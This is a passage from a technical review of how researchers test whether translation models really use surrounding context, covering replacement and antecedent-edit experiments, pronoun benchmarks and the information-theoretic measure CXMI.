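| German, TowerInstruct 13B | 30.8% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| French, concatenation baseline | 51.7% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
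| French, EuroLLM-9B | 34.2% | 0.7% | 36.7% |
| French, TowerInstruct 13B | 35.1% | 14.1% | 40.4% |

Correct context raised EuroLLM's BLEU by 2.2 on German talks but didn't improve its accuracy on German pronouns. The small concatenation baseline's BLEU barely changed, while its pronoun accuracy rose by 14.5 points in German and 13.3 in French. In French, nearly all of the difference between correct and random context comes from correct context helping when the score is pronoun accuracy, and from random context hurting when the score is BLEU on talks. The split between help and harm therefore describes a model on a particular task and doesn't establish how much that model uses context in general.

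The language models' low pronoun scores may partly reflect broader translation failures. On the German items, correct context lowered EuroLLM's COMET score from 61.5 to 43.7, although it had slightly raised the score on talks. Many of these translations went badly wrong, and a garbled translation can miss the pronoun even if the model found the antecedent. In French, using random tokens as context lowered EuroLLM's accuracy to 0.7%, so its robustness on TED talks didn't extend to subtitles.

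A strong reaction to wrong context is not always a good sign either. In *Exposing the Cracks* (2025), a model was given the French idiom "J'ai la chair de poule" (I have goosebumps) to translate, along with a false note defining it as "to feel indifferent". The contradiction with the real meaning appeared in the model's written reasoning, but its translation followed the note. The model was clearly sensitive to its context, but ignoring the note would have produced a better translation.

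### Replacement tests on newer models

The language models in the TED experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Two later studies ran similar tests on models they had fine-tuned to use context when translating or correcting translations.

*Speech Translation Refinement using Large Language Models* fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B to correct automatic transcripts of English talks together with their German translations, three sentences at a time. At test time, the researchers either shuffled the sentences within each talk or swapped sentences between talks. BLEU was 32.4 with the original neighbouring sentences, 31.7 with shuffled ones and 31.3 with sentences from other talks. Pronoun translation accuracy also fell, but by less than one point. The researchers took the decline as evidence that the model uses the document effectively.

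They had also fine-tuned a version of the model on single sentences, and it scored 32.0. Using that as the no-context score suggests that, of the 1.2-point gap between true and swapped neighbouring sentences, 0.4 points came from losing the right sentences and 0.8 from having the wrong ones. The split is approximate because the no-context score comes from a different model. The model also scored below the single-sentence version when given shuffled sentences from the same talk, so sharing a topic wasn't enough to make the extra text helpful.

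*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), provides the clearest evidence of a benefit. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate both with and without the preceding source text. For each training sentence, the model produced two translations with context and two without, and training raised the probability of the one with the best COMET score. The aim was to teach the model to benefit from helpful context and tolerate unhelpful context.

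For the replacement test, they first asked GPT-5 to pick out sentences that need context to be translated accurately. It selected 696 of 5,967 sentences of news commentary and 2,183 of 8,079 sentences from talks. The researchers scored the German translations with a version of COMET that takes the surrounding document into account:

| Test sentences | None | Other-document | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
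| News commentary | 82.50 | 82.52 | 82.71 |
| Talks | 78.06 | 78.02 | 78.70 |

Here the gap between correct and other-document context comes almost entirely from the correct context helping. Irrelevant sentences changed the score by at most 0.04 points, while correct context raised it by 0.21 on news and 0.64 on talks. These gains are small, considering that GPT-5 had chosen the sentences where context should matter most. The training also rewarded high COMET scores, including on this document-level version, so the test isn't fully independent of it. The table covers only the model with the special training, so it doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have given the same result.

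Over whole test sets, the benefit nearly disappears. Averaged over six target languages, this model scored 87.99 on ordinary COMET without context and 88.06 with it. Choosing the better of the two translations for each sentence would give 88.73. Li, Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that context helps some sentences and harms others, and that these effects cancel in the average. That is plausible, but choosing the better of any two different translations raises the average. Repeating the calculation with translations made using context from other documents would show how much of the increase depends on the true context.

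A score can also stay flat because the scoring method fails to detect a drop in quality. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, assembled Korean documents from segments translated by different systems, so that terms and style changed from one segment to the next. Professional translators gave the mixed documents an average of 86.9 out of 100 and the consistent ones 86.1. None of 14 automatic metrics penalised the mixing either. Yet when other raters saw a consistent and a mixed passage side by side, they picked the consistent one in 87.3% of trials. If context mainly helps a model keep its terms and tone consistent, replacing that context could make translations worse without lowering any of these scores.

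### Choices in the test that change the answer

Changing only the prompt can reverse a result. With the generic prompt, Llama-2 13B scored 19.5 BLEU higher in German with correct context than with random tokens. With the explicit prompt, it scored 20.8 BLEU lower with correct context, because that score dropped to 1.7. Mohammed and Niculae found that its translations were mostly repeated words or text in the source language.

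Robustness also depends on the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction reduced the damage from random tokens from 19.3 to 0.7 points for Llama-2 7B and from 8.9 to 0.6 for ALMA 13B. This is probably because the generic prompt leaves the model to infer the task from the example pairs, which random tokens remove. If so, much of these two models' apparent dependence on context was a need to be told the task.

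The source of the target context may also matter. In the 2024 study, the models received their own earlier translations, as they would in real use, while in the 2025 study they received human translations. The concatenation model allows a rough comparison because its no-context BLEU is the same in both studies. Its benefit was −0.1 in German and −0.2 in French with its own translations, and 0.2 in both languages with human ones. These differences are too small to mean much, but the source should matter more for pronouns. A human translation of the previous sentence contains the right noun with the right gender, whereas the model may have used a different noun or mistranslated it.

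How well a model handles a long input depends on its training. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any fine-tuning and found that adding the preceding source text to the prompt lowered its average COMET from 83.9 to 53.8. After fine-tuning on 20,000 sentences per language with context, the same model scored 87.1 with context. The untuned Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 both with and without context. Replacing the context given to the untuned Llama model would have measured mainly how it handles the longer prompt.

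Length can have a similar effect even after fine-tuning. In *DocHPLT*, O'Brien, Malik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on pieces of different lengths, from single sentences to whole documents, and had every version translate whole documents in one pass. On their own test set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.5 BLEU from English into Icelandic after training on single sentences, 32.1 after training on ten-sentence pieces and 26.4 after training on whole documents. On WMT24++, where documents are about half as long, the best training length varied. From English into Urdu, Qwen2.5-7B scored highest after training on single sentences (9.2 BLEU) and lowest after training on whole documents (2.4).

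Once a model can handle the input, more context often adds little. In the speech translation study, validation BLEU rose from 30.3 with single sentences to 31.8 with groups of three, and groups of five to nine scored no higher. Li, Lyu and colleagues varied the context from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and COMET scores changed by less than 0.3.

Kim, Park and Kim compared context lengths on more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did not test wrong context. The models revised existing Korean translations with no context, with the five preceding segments or with the full document. Human raters preferred the revisions made with five segments to those made with the full document, almost regardless of how far back the relevant information lay. For segments that needed little context, they sometimes liked the revisions made without context as much or more. The automatic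 metric XCOMET scored the full-document revisions higher than the five-segment ones throughout, so anyone relying on it would have reached the opposite conclusion about how much context to supply.

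## Changing only the word that decides the translation

Replacing all of the context can show that a model reacts to it, but not which words the model uses. A smaller edit can test that. In the German version of the amusement-park example, changing only *in einem Vergnügungspark* to *in einer Fabrik* (in a factory) means the next sentence needs *sie* instead of *er*. The edited context is still ordinary German, so the model isn't reacting to strange input. A model that takes the gender from the antecedent should switch to *sie*, while one that benefits from the context for some other reason should keep writing *er*.

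If the experimenter goes on scoring against the original pronoun, a good model should now get a very bad score. One that always followed the antecedent would score 0%, far below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three German pronouns. Most models follow it only some of the time. Let $f$ be the share of items on which the model takes the gender from the antecedent, and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

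$$A_{\text{correct}} = f + (1-f)\,g, \qquad A_{\text{edited}} = (1-f)\,g,$$

and the fall from one to the other is exactly $f$. The benefit of context gives a second estimate. If the model does as well on the remaining items as it does with no context, then $g = A_{\text{none}}$ and

$$f = \frac{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}}}{1 - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

If the two estimates agree, the antecedent's gender can account for the whole benefit, but if the fall is much smaller, most of the benefit must come from something the edit did not change.

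### Replacing the antecedent in ContraPro

Mohammed and Niculae (2025) ran this test by replacing the recorded antecedent with a random word of the same part of speech but a different gender. In 0.2% of cases, they accepted any part of speech. They don't specify whether they edited the source or target context, but the gender condition suggests they edited the German or French side, because English nouns have no grammatical gender.

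These are the German results for the small concatenation baseline. The last column is the score the formulas predict if the whole benefit came from the antecedent's gender.

| Score | None | Correct | Edited | Predicted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive accuracy | 46.4% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 34.3% |
| Generative accuracy | 41.7% | 56.2% | 53.5% | 31.3% |

Context raised contrastive accuracy by 14 points, and the edit did not lower it. Generative accuracy fell by 2.7 points, about a ninth of the predicted fall. Even that small fall may not be due to gender, because a random noun can also make the model rephrase the sentence and drop the pronoun. In French, contrastive accuracy fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, which suggests that the model followed the edited word on 5 or 6% of the items. The accuracy of a similar French model in the 2024 study rose from 76% to 85% with context, and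 for a gain of that size the predicted fall is nearly 40 points.

The baseline clearly benefits from context, but the benefit hardly depends on the word that was supposed to provide it. This doesn't prove that the model relies on irrelevant words, because other clues to the noun's gender may remain. If the experimenter changes the noun but not its article, *einem* still shows that the noun isn't feminine. A sentence between the antecedent and the current one may already contain *er*. If only the German side changes, the English context still mentions an amusement park, and the model may know the usual German word for it. The recorded antecedent is also sometimes wrong.

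The edit also lowered the language models' accuracy, but this fall is harder to interpret because most of them had gained little from context. On generative accuracy, EuroLLM-9B gained nothing from context in German. TowerInstruct 13B gained 5.3 points in French, which by the formula above corresponds to following the antecedent on about 8% of items. A larger fall than that could mean that the model followed the new noun, or that an out-of-place word disrupted the translation. Accuracy against the original pronoun is the same in both cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by counting how often the new pronoun appears, or by replacing the antecedent with a random noun of the same gender and checking whether accuracy still falls.

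### Synonyms and harmless additions

Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020), in *ContraCAT*, had already made a cleaner version of the edit. They replaced the German antecedent with a synonym of a different gender and changed the correct pronoun to match. For example, *der Vorhang* (the curtain) became *die Gardine*, and the correct pronoun changed from *er* to *sie*. The meaning stays the same and the English needs no change. The scoring is also the reverse of Mohammed and Niculae's, since a model that matches the pronoun to the noun should keep its accuracy.

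They made two other edits that shouldn't affect the pronoun. One added a phrase such as "it is true:" to the previous sentence. The other gave the antecedent an owner, for example by changing "the voice" to "Maria's voice".

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a concatenation model on about 16.7 million subtitle examples, with one previous sentence in each language as context. It scored 75.4% on the original ContraPro, compared with 46% for a sentence-level model. They also tested a version with extra training meant to stop the model from defaulting to *es*. For this training, they took sentences where *it* refers to something outside the context and added copies with each of the other two German pronouns. The table gives contrastive accuracy before and after each edit.

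| Edit | Items | Original model | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added phrase | 12,000 | 75% → 64% | 85% → 81% |
| Added owner | 3,838 | 73% → 58% | 95% → 85% |
| Synonym of another gender | 1,531 | 70% → 64% | 93% → 67% |

If the original model had kept its old pronouns in the synonym test, it could have scored at most 30% on the new ones. It scored 64%, so it changed its pronoun along with the noun on at least a third of the items. The concatenation baseline in the 2025 study seems to have done this far less often. The original model had much more training data than that baseline, from the same kind of text as the test. The edit in the synonym test was also more thorough because it changed the article as well as the noun, and a synonym fits the sentence better than a random word.

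The retrained model probably followed the noun slightly more often than the original model, even though its accuracy fell further after the edit. In the last row of the table, the extra training raised accuracy by 23 points before the edit but only 3 points after it. The retrained model scored 93% before the edit and 67% after it, so it must have been right both times on at least 60% of the items. For the original model, Stojanovski and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 edited items and found 14 that went from right to wrong, which means it was right both times on about 56%. Four of those 14 involved questionable synonyms.

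The harmless additions lowered the original model's score more than the synonyms did. Neither "it is true" nor Maria is a possible antecedent for *it*, yet adding them lowered the score by 11 and 15 points. The model still scored well above the sentence-level model. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that it links pronouns to nouns, but probably with brittle rules of thumb.

### Which rules of thumb?

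To find out, they wrote templates, short artificial passages in which they control every word. Each has a first sentence with at least one noun and a second sentence with *it*. When two nouns could be the antecedent, their German translations have different genders, so the pronoun the model prefers shows which noun it picked.

The model could usually match a pronoun to a noun's gender. In passages like "I saw a cat. It was big", with 2,051 different nouns, it produced the right pronoun 94% of the time. It was much worse when it had to choose between two nouns. After "The cat ate the cookie", the sentence "It was hungry" can only be about the cat, but on items of this kind the model was right 55.7% of the time, little better than picking one of the two nouns at random. When one candidate was a person and the other an animal, it produced *es* every time, regardless of the nouns.

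Repeated words should also have helped the model identify the antecedent. If the cat ate and the dog drank, the "It" in "It ate a lot" refers to the cat. The model was right 64.1% of the time when the repeated verb came from the first clause and 39.0% when it came from the second, which suggests that it tended to choose the animal mentioned first. Where the subject and the object were equally good antecedents, it chose the object 72.3% of the time. The verb could decide the pronoun even when there was no antecedent. For "She unlocked it", the model preferred the feminine *sie*, presumably because people mostly unlock doors and the German for door, *Tür*, is feminine.

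Rules like these can do well on real subtitles, where the previous sentence often has one obvious candidate. The extra training raised the ContraPro score by ten points, but it raised accuracy on repeated words only from 47% to 51% and slightly lowered accuracy on the hungry-cat items. It also lowered accuracy from 96% to 46% on a case ContraPro doesn't test, where *it* refers to an event and has to be translated as *es*, as in "The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise."

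The templates are very different from natural text, and the model was a small one from 2020 with one sentence of context, so other systems may not show these particular behaviors.

### Right answers that don't need the context

A model that always writes the same pronoun will sometimes be right. If each test item comes in two versions that need different pronouns, the model gets one right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. If it gets credit only when both versions are right, it scores 0%.

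Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, used this stricter count for translation from English into Italian. Their sentences mention a profession and reveal the person's gender with *he* or *she*, as in "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." Italian has different words for a male and a female librarian. The 7B version of Llama-2 chose the right gender in 48.9% of sentences but got both halves of a pair right in only 13.1%. TowerInstruct 7B scored 58.6% and 36.7%. The pronoun is in the same sentence as the profession, so the gap between each model's two scores doesn't directly measure the use of earlier sentences, but it does show how much of an ordinary accuracy score can come from defaults. Llama-2 was right for 80.8% of the men and 23.3% of the women.

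*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* includes a similar count for context from earlier sentences. The researchers had each model translate every test item with and without the context, then counted the items it got right only with context. Their larger OpusMT model, an English-French concatenation model, was trained with zero to four previous sentences, so it could handle both conditions. The first of the three test sets consists of subtitles with ambiguous pronouns, and the other two are from DiscEvalMT, a set of handwritten examples.

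| Test | Right with context | Right only with context | Right either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 83% | 58% | 25% |
| Pronouns in DiscEvalMT | 68% | 31% | 37% |
| Word choice in DiscEvalMT | 38% | 10% | 28% |

On the subtitles, most of the correct translations depended on context. For word choice, nearly three quarters of the correct answers would have been correct without it. The researchers attribute those answers to the model's biases, such as defaulting to masculine pronouns or to the most frequent sense of a word. The model had also trained on about 11,000 examples much like the subtitle test, which may be why context helped most on the subtitles.

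The middle column is a better measure of benefit than plain accuracy, but it leaves out items the model got wrong only because of the context. It may also underestimate reliance, since a model can use the antecedent on an item it would have guessed correctly. Like plain accuracy, it doesn't identify which words changed the translation.

### Reasoning models and the river that changes gender

DiscEvalMT is designed to keep models from scoring well by guessing. In one group of items, the first English sentence mentions a river and the second is "It feels great to finally see it." French has two words for river, *rivière* (feminine) and *fleuve* (masculine). Each appears in one version of the given French context, and the correct pronoun changes with it. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes two more versions that mistranslate the antecedent, one with a feminine noun and one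 with a masculine noun. The correct pronoun must still agree with the noun in the given context. The English is the same in all four versions, so a model that ignores the French context chooses the same pronoun each time and scores 50%.

Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) tested twelve language models on this set in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*. In their contrastive task, they put two French translations in the prompt and asked the model to pick the correct one. They compared simple prompts with a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. They used half of the 200 pronoun items to develop the prompts and the other half for testing. They showed each item twice, swapping the order of the two translations.

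On the test half, GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time with the reasoning prompt, compared with 88 to 92% for the simple prompts. On word choice, its accuracy rose from 94% to 96%. The best earlier result Ataee and colleagues list for a plain concatenation model is 82% on pronouns and 55% on word choice. But with the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 fell to 88%, from 94% with the simplest prompt, and Llama 3.2 scored 50% because it almost always chose the option in the same position.

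These scores are good evidence that language models can connect a pronoun to a noun in the previous sentence. The models in the study are already old, with none more recent than early 2025. However, the reasoning prompt tells the model to find the pronoun and then the text it refers to, so high accuracy shows only that the model can use the antecedent when told to look for it. It may not do so unprompted while translating a document. Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025) similarly found, in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*, that language models encode knowledge of such links between sentences but still struggle to translate pronouns and to keep word choice consistent.

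Ataee and colleagues also had the models write their own translations of the second sentence, given the French version of the first. On the pronoun items, reasoning raised GPT-4o's BLEU from 49 to 54 but left its COMET score almost unchanged at 0.91. The researchers scored these translations only with general metrics and didn't count the correct pronouns, so there is no figure for the models' own translations to compare with the 97%.

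### Why choosing correctly and writing correctly differ

The difference between the two kinds of accuracy can be large. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2024), in *Evaluation and large-scale training for contextual machine translation*, trained several large concatenation models and tested them on ContraPro items whose antecedent is in an earlier sentence. The models saw the same sentences in training and differed in which of them came with context:

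| Training examples with context | Contrastive | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Random context only | 43.3% | 35.5% |
| Translated web pages | 75.1% | 37.0% |
| Translated web pages and German originals | 77.0% | 40.9% |
| German originals only | 80.8% | 66.8% |

"German originals" are documents written in German, which Post and Junczys-Dowmunt machine-translated into English to get the source side. The bottom three models are within six points of one another on contrastive accuracy, but the last one generates the correct pronoun far more often than the other two, which barely improve on the model trained with random context.

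Part of the general gap arises because the contrastive test gives the model fewer options than free translation does. Suppose that, after the context, a model gives *das* (that) a probability of 0.4, *er* 0.3, *sie* 0.2 and *es* 0.1, and that the rest of the sentence is equally likely after each. The contrastive test compares only the last three, so the model passes by preferring *er*, the correct pronoun. When the model translates freely, it will probably begin with *das*, and the script will mark the translation wrong even if *das* is acceptable.

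The context differs too, since the model continues from a human translation in the contrastive test and from its own output in free translation. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that many of the translated web pages were machine-translated one sentence at a time, and so have wrong pronouns. A model trained on such pages may have learned that text resembling machine translation tends to continue with *es*, whatever the antecedent. Its own output resembles machine translation more than the human context does, which would explain why it does badly only in free translation.

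Contrastive tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* tests whether models prefer sentences in which a random German noun has been replaced with *Ding* (thing), an error that translation systems hardly ever make. Small models trained to imitate a larger one preferred the version with *Ding* 5.3% of the time when the original sentences were written by humans, but 1.3% of the time when they were machine translations. The models ranked the human-written sentences less reliably because these were less like what the models would write themselves.

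Generative accuracy has its own weakness, because it depends on which translations the scoring script counts as correct. *MT-GenEval* tests gender in translation, and in part of it the only clue to the gender is in the previous sentence. Its official metric counts a translation as correct if it contains no word of the wrong gender, so an empty translation gets a perfect score. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) therefore also requires a word of the right gender. By this standard, accuracy averaged over eight languages rose from 47.0% without context to 67.5% with the surrounding paragraph. Explicit instructions raised it to 72.9%, so the models didn't always get from the paragraph what they could get from a direct instruction.

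### Test sentences that a model may have seen

Since ContraPro's sentences come from public subtitles, a model trained on subtitles may have seen the exact translations it is tested on and could get the pronoun right from memory. To prevent this, Stojanovski and colleagues removed from their training data every document that contributed to ContraPro, along with the exact duplicates that remained elsewhere. Mohammed and Niculae say that NLLB, one of their baselines, may have been contaminated. For most language models, only the developer can check for this.

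A model that has memorized the reference translation would score higher both with and without context, and it would keep producing the original pronoun after an experimenter edits the antecedent. An unchanged score after the edit could therefore mean that the model has memorized the reference. This is unlikely for the 2025 study's concatenation baseline, which was trained on TED talks, but it is a real possibility for a language model trained on much of the web.

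DiscEvalMT has been public since 2018, with the answers included, so a large model may have memorized them. Memorizing the second sentence of each item isn't enough, because both pronouns are correct somewhere in the set. The model would have to memorize which French context goes with which answer, which might be possible with only 200 pronoun items. Testing GPT-4o on new items with different nouns, written after it finished training, would show how much of its 97% depends on having seen the published ones.

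## Comparing probabilities with and without context

A general way to test for context use is to force-decode a human translation twice, once with the preceding sentences and once without them, and compare the two probabilities. This works on any text with a reference translation, needs no annotations, and gives a value for every word. Pronoun tests require a list of pronouns, and editing an antecedent requires finding it first. Neither covers the many other translation choices that may depend on context, such as terminology or level of formality.

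Conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI) is the average of this comparison over a test set. Its name comes from information theory, and its main weaknesses follow from how it is derived.

### From entropy to CXMI

Entropy measures uncertainty. If $p$ is the true probability of each possible outcome of $Y$, then

$$H(Y) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(Y)].$$

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats. Suppose $Y$ is the German pronoun for *it*, and the current English sentence leaves *er*, *sie* and *es* equally likely. The entropy of $Y$ is then $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. If the previous sentence always determines the pronoun, it reduces the entropy to zero.

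Nobody knows the true probabilities of translations, so an experimenter has to use a model's probabilities, $q$. This gives the cross-entropy

$$H_q(Y) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(Y)],$$

in which the outcomes still occur with their true frequencies but the logarithm contains the model's probabilities. If a model gives *es* a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, although all three are equally common, its cross-entropy is 1.24 nats. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy. The difference, here 0.14 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures the model's error.

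For two particular outcomes $a$ and $b$, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = \log\frac{p(b\mid a)}{p(b)}.$$

The pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$ is positive if $a$ makes $b$ more likely. Its average over all pairs is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$. *L²M* (2025) lists the identity $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, so mutual information is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$.

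Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, replaced the entropies with cross-entropies to get cross-mutual information:

$$\mathrm{XMI}(X\to Y) = H_{q_{\text{LM}}}(Y) - H_{q_{\text{MT}}}(Y\mid X).$$

Bugliarello and colleagues define cross-mutual information (XMI) as the target sentence's cross-entropy under a language model that doesn't see the source, minus its cross-entropy under a translation model that does. They wanted to compare how hard different languages are to translate, which BLEU scores in different target languages can't show. In their test on European Parliament proceedings, an English sentence had an average cross-entropy of 154.2 bits without its source and 57.3 bits with it, so the source supplied 96.9 bits. True mutual information is the same in both directions, but XMI was 98.0 bits from English into Finnish and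 92.1 from Finnish into English. Bugliarello and colleagues note that this difference mostly reflects the shortcomings of the models.

To measure the effect of context, Fernandes and colleagues kept the source sentence in both terms and added the context $C$ to the second:

$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C\to Y\mid X) = H_q(Y\mid X) - H_q(Y\mid X,C).$$

On a test set of $N$ sentences, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q(y_i\mid x_i,C_i)}{q(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

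A follow-up, *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), introduced the pointwise version, P-CXMI, which is the same logarithm for one sentence or one word. For the word at position $t$,

$$\text{P-CXMI}(y_{i,t}) = \log\frac{q(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x_i,C_i)}{q(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x_i)}.$$

The values for the words add up to the value for the sentence. With this sign convention, a positive value means that context raised the probability. The formula in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* has the opposite sign because it has the probability with context in the numerator but keeps the minus sign from the original definition, which has that probability in the denominator.

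Suppose context raises the probability of *sie* from 0.2 to 0.6 in a ten-word sentence and leaves the probabilities of the other nine words unchanged. The sentence's log-probability rises by $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or 1.10 nats, which is 0.11 nats per word. If one sentence in twenty contains such a pronoun and the rest gain nothing, the CXMI of the test set is 0.055 nats per sentence.

The same 1.10 nats could also come from context raising the probability of each of ten words from 0.50 to 0.56, in a sentence that may contain nothing ambiguous. The ratio can also be large for a word the model will almost certainly not choose, even with context. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a gain of 2.30 nats, over twice the gain for *sie*.

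### How the model's errors enter the measure

CXMI would be true conditional mutual information if the model's probabilities were correct. To see what happens when they aren't, write each cross-entropy as an entropy plus an error:

$$H_q(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) + E_{\text{none}}, \qquad H_q(Y\mid X,C) = H(Y\mid X,C) + E_{\text{context}}.$$

Both errors are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, so neither can be negative. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

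$$\mathrm{CXMI} = I(Y;C\mid X) + E_{\text{none}} - E_{\text{context}}.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the texts, and it can't be negative because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. The other two terms depend on the model. The table applies the formula to the pronoun example, where the true mutual information is 1.10 nats.

| Without context | With context | $E_{\text{none}}$ | $E_{\text{context}}$ | CXMI |
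|---|---|---|---|---|
| *es* 0.6, others 0.2 each | Correct pronoun 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| *es* 0.6, others 0.2 each | Same as without | 0.14 | 1.24 | 0 |
| *es* 0.6, others 0.2 each | Correct pronoun 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.61 | −0.37 |
| *es* 0.98, others 0.01 each | Correct pronoun 0.6 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 2.57 |

CXMI is negative in the third row because the context misleads the model. The models in the first and last rows perform equally well with context, but the last model's CXMI is more than three times as high because it performs so badly without context. Its CXMI is also more than twice the information the context contains.

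A model always trained with context may be in a similar position. Llama-2 13B may be too, because it could hardly translate TED talks unless its prompt included example translations, from the same talk or elsewhere.

If two different models computed the probabilities with and without context, a difference between the probabilities could be due to architecture, training or random initialization. Fernandes and colleagues therefore compute both with a single model, which they train on varying amounts of context. This removes those causes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is equally well prepared for both conditions.

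A higher CXMI doesn't mean that one model uses context better than another. The mutual information is the same for every model on the same test set, so any difference in CXMI comes from the models' errors. If a model gets better at guessing the translation from the current sentence alone, its CXMI can fall even if its translations with context are as good as before.

### Source or target context, and how much of it

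Fernandes and colleagues trained English-German and English-French concatenation models on about 200,000 sentence pairs from talks. They also trained larger versions, starting with 82 million pairs of web text for German and 104 million for French. In each case one model received up to four preceding source sentences and another up to four preceding target sentences.

Most of the gain came from the first sentence of context. Further sentences added less and less, and some sentences of source context lowered CXMI. In the small models, CXMI was somewhat higher for target context than for source context. The gap was wider in the large German models, because pretraining raised CXMI for target context while source context contributed almost nothing.

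Part of the advantage of target context may come from how CXMI is computed. The target context is the human translation of the preceding sentences. As in the tests of language models on TED talks, this context may reveal the translator's habits as well as the genders of nouns.

CXMI was compared with success on contrastive tests to check whether it reflects context use. An item counted as a success if the model chose the correct translation with context and the wrong one without. The correlation between an item's success and its CXMI was 0.365 on ContraPro, 0.315 on the French pronouns in DiscEvalMT and 0.206 on DiscEvalMT's word-choice items. Giving the model two, three or four sentences of context instead of one barely changed the ContraPro correlation.

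These correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in success that CXMI accounts for, which is about 13%, 10% and 4%. Some correlation is expected anyway, because both measures improve when context raises the probability of the same reference sentence. The measures differ when context affects words that the correct and wrong translations share. If context makes *Vergnügungspark* or *Saison* more likely, CXMI rises, but the ranking of the translations may not change because the wrong ones contain those words too.

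### Context-aware word dropout

Fernandes and colleagues found that models used little context, so they tried to make them use more. Their method, context-aware word dropout, replaces random words in the current source sentence with a placeholder during training but leaves the context intact. This encourages the model to use the neighbouring sentences to fill in the missing information. At test time, the model receives the full sentence.

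CXMI rose steadily with the share of words dropped. To test the effect on translation, the researchers trained separate models with a fixed amount of context. The table gives results for small English-German models with dropout of 0, 10 and 20%, averaged over three training runs. Pronoun accuracy is contrastive accuracy on ContraPro.

| Model | BLEU | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 26.36 / 27.26 / 26.97 | 43.0% (no dropout) |
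| Concatenation, target context | 26.60 / 27.36 / 27.33 | 57.4 / 58.7 / 60.7% |
| Concatenation, source and target | 26.85 / 27.72 / 27.21 | 61.1 / 66.0 / 65.5% |
| Multi-encoder, target context | 26.64 / 27.45 / 27.31 | 42.9 / 47.3 / 47.6% |

The first row is a control for regularisation. Without context, the method is ordinary word dropout, yet 10% dropout raised BLEU by 0.90. The context-aware models gained 0.76 to 0.87, so their improvement in BLEU is not evidence that they were using context better.

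Pronouns provide better evidence, although the comparison lacks a context-free model trained with dropout. That gap matters most for the multi-encoder model, whose accuracy rises from 42.9% to 47.6% with dropout. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that dropout lets it start using context. But a context-free model with pretraining scored 46.6%, so a generally better model can gain nearly as much without seeing any context. General improvement can't explain a higher score on the French pronoun test, because a model without context must score exactly 50%. The multi-encoder model rose from 49.7% to 52.5% on that test, a gain of only five or six items out of 200.

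In the concatenation models, CXMI and pronoun accuracy both rose. In the pretrained German models, however, dropout had no clear effect on pronoun accuracy. It also slightly lowered the BLEU of the model with only target context, from 35.2 to 34.9 and then 34.8.

Not all of the additional CXMI came from resolving ambiguity. Of three examples that Fernandes and colleagues print, two involve the gender of a pronoun, and dropout raised their CXMI by 0.25 and 0.33. The largest increase, 0.53, was for the third example, "It was more entertaining", whose reference translation is only *und unterhaltsamer* ("and more entertaining"). The translator had continued the previous German sentence instead of starting a new one. The context helps the model predict this fragment, but a full sentence would have been just as correct.

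### Using P-CXMI to find what depends on context

*When Does Translation Require Context?* used P-CXMI to look for context-dependent words without deciding beforehand what kinds to expect. The study trained a small model for translation from English into each of 14 languages, using TED talks and zero to three sentences of target context. It then looked at which parts of speech had the highest average P-CXMI, then which vocabulary items did, and finally which individual words in particular sentences had the highest values.

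They identified five phenomena from the patterns. Three were choosing a pronoun, matching the level of formality, and translating a repeated name or term consistently (lexical cohesion). The fourth was ellipsis, where English omits a word that the target language needs. The fifth was verb form, which earlier tests had not covered. For example, English has one simple past tense, while Spanish distinguishes several past forms.

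They then wrote rules to find such words automatically. The resulting tagger, MuDA (Multilingual Discourse-Aware), doesn't compute P-CXMI itself. It works on a reference translation and its source, with software that aligns their words:

| Phenomenon | When MuDA tags a target word |
|---|---|
| Pronouns | The English pronoun has several possible translations, and its antecedent is outside the current sentence |
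| Formality | The word marks a level of formality that has already appeared in the document, or is on a list of honorific words |
| Lexical cohesion | The same pair of source word and translation has occurred at least three times in earlier sentences |
| Verb form | The verb has a form that English doesn't distinguish, and another verb in that form has appeared earlier |
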